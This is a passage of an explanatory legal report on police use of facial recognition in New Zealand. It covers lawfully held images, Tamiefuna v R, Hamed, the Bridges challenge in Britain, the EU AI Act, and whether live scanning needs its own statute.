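It would be better to have someone outside the investigation approve each search. The committee recommended that gardaí apply to a District Court judge instead of a senior officer, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Committee wants clarity on garda FRT use* (2024). A judge could limit the search to particular footage and a particular suspect. Judicial approval would do more to control the scope of a search than what police do afterwards. A judge signed the arrest warrant in the Lipps case, but judges have to rely largely on what the police put in the application.

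### Which images do police lawfully hold?

The low rating for database searches assumes that police were entitled to have the photographs. The offender images that New Zealand Police planned to make searchable in 2021 covered 800,000 people in a country of about five million, and Police expected to add about 50,000 records a year.

The Policing Act 2008 allows police to photograph suspects in lawful custody. Police must destroy the photographs as soon as practicable if they decide not to charge the suspect or if a court acquits the suspect. They may keep the photographs after a conviction. The "offender" database also includes some people with no conviction, because police may keep photographs after diversion (a scheme that lets some people avoid a conviction), certain Youth Court orders or a discharge without conviction.

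Police also lawfully hold firearms licence photographs, but people supplied these to get a licence, not because anyone suspected them of a crime. For that reason, Lynch's 2020 report criticised the plan to make them searchable. Since January 2021 the application form has included a notice that police may use the image for other law enforcement purposes, but applicants can't refuse this and still get a licence. Lynch and Chen thought it was only one step further to make driver licence photographs searchable, which would cover most of the population.

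The position was much less clear for photographs that officers took outside custody. Lynch and Chen heard that officers sometimes emailed pictures to themselves to attach to a file later, and that Police had no central access to photographs on officers' work phones. None of these images fed into the facial recognition system, but Lynch and Chen warned that merging police image collections and making them searchable would create "a significant power".

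Some of those photographs showed Māori youths whom police in Wairarapa did not suspect of any offence. Officers took the pictures in August 2020 without informed consent. Lynch and Chen believed the common law allowed officers to take such pictures, though they called the practice stigmatising. The Independent Police Conduct Authority and the Privacy Commissioner were still investigating when Lynch and Chen wrote. In 2022 the two bodies concluded that officers had routinely taken and kept photographs unlawfully.

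In *Tamiefuna v R* (2025), an officer had photographed a passenger at a roadside stop, and the picture later helped connect the passenger with a robbery. The Supreme Court held that taking and keeping the picture was an unreasonable search under section 21 of the Bill of Rights Act. In New Zealand law, a search includes any state intrusion into a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the passenger still had some privacy even while standing in public. No software matched his face, but the ruling still affects facial recognition because police can't call an image lawfully held if they took it in an unlawful search.

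The government responded by proposing to change the Policing Act so that police could collect images in public for intelligence purposes. This would let police lawfully hold more photographs. If officers may photograph a teenager on a footpath and keep the picture, a rule limiting searches to lawfully held images no longer protects him. He would need a separate rule about which of those images police may search.

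## Does live use need its own legislation?

Whether police may put a live facial recognition camera on a street is a separate legal question from which photographs they may search. In 2020 Lynch and colleagues found that no New Zealand statute prohibited such cameras or specifically authorised them. They concluded from the case law that police could use them in public without specific legislation, but thought Parliament should consider passing some.

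### Can police do whatever a citizen can do?

Anyone in New Zealand may film the street from a footpath. The courts have generally allowed police to do whatever a citizen may lawfully do, unless a statute or the common law (law made by judges) forbids it. Under the Search and Surveillance Act 2012, police need no warrant to film in a public place if they do not trespass. They can apply for a warrant to use a surveillance device with facial recognition, but Lynch and Chen had not heard of them doing so.

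In *Hamed v R*, the Supreme Court of New Zealand (2011) considered a case where police had entered land under invalid warrants and secretly filmed people there. All the judges agreed that this was a trespass, and a majority kept the rule that police may do what citizens may do. The Chief Justice, Sian Elias, disagreed with the rule. She argued that citizens may do anything the law doesn't forbid, but officials may act only where the law gives them authority. She reasoned that giving officials the same freedom as everyone else would destroy the freedom of individuals.

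Elias also criticised the earlier cases behind the majority's rule. One relied on a 1979 English decision that police could tap a telephone because nothing made it unlawful, and the European Court of Human Rights later disagreed with that decision. In general, she would accept authority from either a statute or the common law, but for intrusive searches she wanted authority in enacted law and refused to read it into general policing powers.

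Lynch and Chen prefer her view. If it were the law, police would need a statute that permits live facial recognition, and the absence of a ban wouldn't be enough. But hers was a minority view, so it doesn't bind other courts.

The majority's rule may be weaker now than in 2011. In the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Tamiefuna v R* (2025), the case about the photographed passenger, three of the five judges said the extent of police search powers at common law was no longer quite so simple to work out. Parliament has since passed detailed rules on searches and police photographs, which courts have to take into account.

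### Is a live scan a search?

Even where police are allowed to film, section 21 of the Bill of Rights Act requires any search to be reasonable. In *Hamed*, Justice Blanchard thought that filming a public place would not usually be a search, because people there expect others to see them. He accepted that it might be a search if the equipment captured something the naked eye could not see, such as an infra-red image.

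The Court of Appeal considered that kind of equipment in *Lorigan v R* in 2012. Police suspected a man of making and distributing methamphetamine and wanted to know who visited his house. With a landowner's permission, they set up an ordinary camera and later one with night vision, both covering only what anyone could see from the street. The court held that the ordinary filming was not a search but the night-vision filming was. The Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal, according to the Courts of New Zealand's *L v R* (2012).

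Lynch and colleagues extended this reasoning to facial recognition. They thought a court would be "likely" to call its use a search, because the software does what a person watching a street can't. Elsewhere in the same report, they said only that there was a reasonable argument that it might be one. Lynch and Chen later wrote that it "could" be, and advised Police to get a legal opinion before deciding to use the technology.

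This caution seems right, because the analogy with night vision isn't exact. A night-vision camera records a picture that nobody on the street could see. A facial recognition camera can use ordinary pictures of faces in plain view, but it compares them with thousands of photographs, which is beyond human ability. Whether a judge finds that there was a search might therefore depend on whether they consider the processing as well as the picture.

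*Tamiefuna* supports looking at both how police take an image and what they do with it. The judges considered both, and they suggested that a broad approach might be needed to stop new technology from eroding the right. But they stressed that the officer had targeted one man and stored the man's picture with his name, which ordinary CCTV generally doesn't do. A live camera does target the people on its watchlist, but the argument is weaker for a passer-by who matches nobody and whose template the system deletes at once.

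Calling a live scan a search would not make it unlawful either. In *Lorigan*, the court found the night filming reasonable, largely because no law prohibited it and a citizen could have done the same. That reasoning looks less secure after *Tamiefuna*. The Supreme Court of New Zealand held in that case that the common law gives police no general power to search people for information that might be useful one day. The judges distinguished *Lorigan* because police there were investigating specific suspected offending, as they would be in a live search for a known gunman. A routine deployment with thousands of people on the watchlist is harder to classify, since police are looking for specific people but scan everybody.

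It could take years for a New Zealand court to decide any of this. Lynch and colleagues thought the question would most likely arise in a criminal trial, when a defendant objected to evidence that police had found using facial recognition. Even if police had obtained the evidence improperly, the judge could admit it after weighing the impropriety against the need for an effective justice system. In *Hamed*, Elias herself would have admitted footage of vehicles on a road while excluding the rest of the secret filming. Only someone being prosecuted could raise such an objection, so the woman who walked past the camera without triggering an alert would have no trial in which to raise it.

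### What the courts decided in *Bridges*

In Britain, someone who had only been scanned did get to court. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police after its cameras scanned his face on two occasions. The force drew up a watchlist for each deployment. It immediately deleted the biometric data of people who did not match, but kept the CCTV footage for 31 days.

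In September 2019, the High Court ruled for the police. It held that their common law powers covered live facial recognition and that data protection law, official codes and the force's own policies controlled its use adequately. The judges said that police needed a statute for physical intrusions, such as entering a home or interfering with someone's body, but not for methods that only gather information, among which they included live facial recognition.

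Lynch and colleagues call this distinction "too blunt". Police usually have to touch people to take their fingerprints, so people know it is happening. A camera can measure a face from across the street without the person knowing, so facial recognition is in some ways more intrusive. They also point out that facial recognition doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the information comes from a person's body.

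This criticism of using touch as the test seems fair, but it doesn't show that every informational intrusion needs a statute, since an officer who writes down someone's description also collects information about that person's body. The secrecy and scale of live scanning are better reasons for treating it differently.

Bridges won his appeal in August 2020, but the Court of Appeal agreed with the High Court that police did not need a statute. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, any interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law", so the rules governing it have to be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. South Wales Police's existing rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The court also found that the force had not properly assessed the data protection risks and had never checked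 whether the software was unacceptably biased by race or sex. However, it held that the interference with privacy was proportionate.

South Wales Police did not appeal against the result, which Lynch and colleagues describe as "a pyrrhic victory for civil libertarians". A police force could meet the main objection by writing a more precise policy, without waiting for Parliament.

The judgment would help a New Zealander even less. The European Convention doesn't apply there, and the Bill of Rights Act contains no separate right to privacy. Lynch and colleagues thought nobody could bring the same kind of challenge in New Zealand. They also noticed that a New Zealand Police privacy assessment still described the use of facial recognition in *Bridges* as compliant with human rights, a finding that had been overturned on appeal.

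### What do Lynch and her co-authors ask Parliament to do?

Lynch and colleagues take different positions on legislation in different publications. In recommendation 10 of the 2020 report, they ask the government only to consider legislating. They suggest a statute on how police collect, keep and compare biometrics, and a clear legislative framework for collecting, retaining and comparing facial images across government agencies. Neither proposal is specific to live use, so both could also cover a retrospective search of prisoner photographs.

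Recommendation 15 concerns what should be in place before anyone lifts the moratorium. It would make four principles mandatory whenever the state uses facial recognition in public places:

- Use is limited to serious crime.
- Use is limited to specific locations.
- There is a reasonable suspicion.
- Someone independent oversees or authorises it.

Reasonable suspicion is hard to apply to a crowd, because police can't suspect everyone who walks past a camera. Presumably they would need grounds to suspect the person they are looking for.

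The recommendation doesn't require these principles to be in an Act of Parliament, though "mandated" suggests something more binding than advice. The authors do support a Law Commission recommendation for a policy statement on public surveillance in the Search and Surveillance Act. The Commission had also raised the option of requiring authorisation for some public surveillance. An officer filming an incident would not need authorisation, since any bystander could do the same, but systematic CCTV linked to facial recognition might.

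Lynch and colleagues are firmer elsewhere in the report. They endorse a British House of Commons committee's call for a moratorium until there is a legislative framework and a system of oversight, and they consider it relevant to New Zealand. They also quote the Biometrics Commissioner for England and Wales, who argued that without legislation the rules would come from one court case after another. The Commissioner said this would slow down police who wanted to try new biometrics, and that most judges would rather Parliament decided.

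A new statute is not among the 2021 review's seven conditions for ending the pause on live use. Lynch and Campbell make the strongest call for legislation in *Principled Regulation of Facial Recognition Technology*, a later chapter on state use of the technology in Australia and New Zealand, published in a Cambridge University Press handbook. They favour specific legislation with a code of conduct, and conclude that the state should use facial recognition only with "explicit statutory authorisation" and after an ethical review. They also want independent approval of operations and a strong regulator, and suggest Scotland's Biometrics Commissioner as a model for the regulator.

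This conclusion covers every use by the state. Read literally, it would require a statute before an officer could use facial recognition to unlock a work phone. Lynch and Campbell want to restrict dangerous uses while keeping less hazardous ones, so they probably have in mind an Act that would permit low-risk uses as a group. Either way, they don't argue that only live use needs a statute.

### How current rules treat the two uses

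Police policy does separate live from retrospective use. New Zealand Police's August 2024 chapter relied on the AI Act's "significant delay" test. It let trained and authorised staff carry out retrospective facial recognition if the images had been lawfully obtained or accessed and the search was part of an active investigation or had another lawful basis. Staff were to keep an audit log where possible. The force considered that the risks of live use outweighed the benefits in New Zealand. It would not decide to introduce live use until it fully understood the effects and had consulted communities.

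As an exception, an officer of at least Superintendent rank could authorise a one-off live use in "rare and extreme circumstances" with an immediate risk to life. This fits the case of the armed suspect at large, but nobody outside Police had to approve the decision, even afterwards. It is also unclear what equipment Police would use, because they stated in the same policy that they did not use the live facial recognition in other organisations' camera systems.

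Lynch and Campbell criticised earlier Police guidance on trials of new technology because it didn't mention rights such as free expression and peaceful protest. The 2024 policy partly addressed this by requiring facial recognition to be proportionate, taking human rights and privacy into account. It still left Police to judge whether a use met that standard.

New Zealand now also has a Biometric Processing Privacy Code, which the Privacy Commissioner issued in 2025 and which took effect that November. Lynch and colleagues had recommended a code of practice for biometric information five years earlier. The Code requires organisations, including Police, to have good reason to think that automated biometric processing will work and that its benefits are proportionate to the privacy risk. It applies to both live and retrospective matching and, like the privacy principles it modifies, contains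 exceptions for law enforcement.

The European Union has put the distinction between live and retrospective use into legislation. Article 5 of the AI Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use those exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use, normally in advance. These rules have applied since 2 February 2025.

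Lynch and Campbell noted, before the EU had settled the final text, that the ban left out retrospective police use. Article 26(10) partly fills that gap by requiring police to get approval for a retrospective search from a judicial or administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours, and by prohibiting untargeted searches with no link to a crime. Police don't need approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence, so the search for the unknown robber might not need it. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this provision, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it, along with other rules on high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027.

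Ireland has a partial exemption from both provisions, so its own law matters more. The Garda bill that the Irish justice committee examined in 2024 covered only retrospective use, which left live use for separate legislation.

In 2026, the Metropolitan Police defeated a High Court challenge to its use of live facial recognition. The British government had begun consulting in December 2025 on a new legal framework for police use of the technology.

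### Who can change the rules, and who can enforce them?

A cautious police policy and a cautious statute could have the same wording, but they would differ in how easily someone could change them and in what a member of the public could do if police broke them.

| Type of rule in New Zealand | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Police policy | Police | Police managers and internal committees |
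| Privacy code | The Privacy Commissioner | The Commissioner, then the Human Rights Review Tribunal |
| Statute | Parliament | The courts, or a regulator that the statute names |

A policy is the easiest kind of rule to change. In 2020, Lynch and colleagues worried that a new Commissioner of Police could reverse the decision not to use live facial recognition without asking Parliament. Lynch and Campbell suspect that police forces limit themselves as much because of public opinion as out of principle. If so, a shocking crime could quickly change the policy. But police can also change a policy faster than Parliament can act when a technology turns out to be worse than expected.

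Policies are weak on enforcement too. New Zealand Police gave oversight of the 2024 policy to an internal committee, which was to receive yearly statistics from each unit using the technology. The policy also allowed covert uses that Police would not disclose. These had to follow the same rules, but outsiders would have had no way to check whether they did.

Lynch and Chen explain that under the privacy code, someone who thinks an organisation has breached their privacy can complain to the Privacy Commissioner and then take the case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. The complainant doesn't have to be on trial, so a passer-by can use this route if she finds out that she was scanned.

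A statute can do more if Parliament uses it to require a judge's approval, create a regulator and give people a right to compensation. But Parliament could also pass an Act that let police use live facial recognition wherever they liked. Such an Act would remove much of the legal doubt that now gives police a reason to be careful, and New Zealand courts couldn't strike it down for breaching the Bill of Rights. A permissive Act is a realistic possibility, because the government responded to *Tamiefuna* by proposing wider powers to collect images in public.
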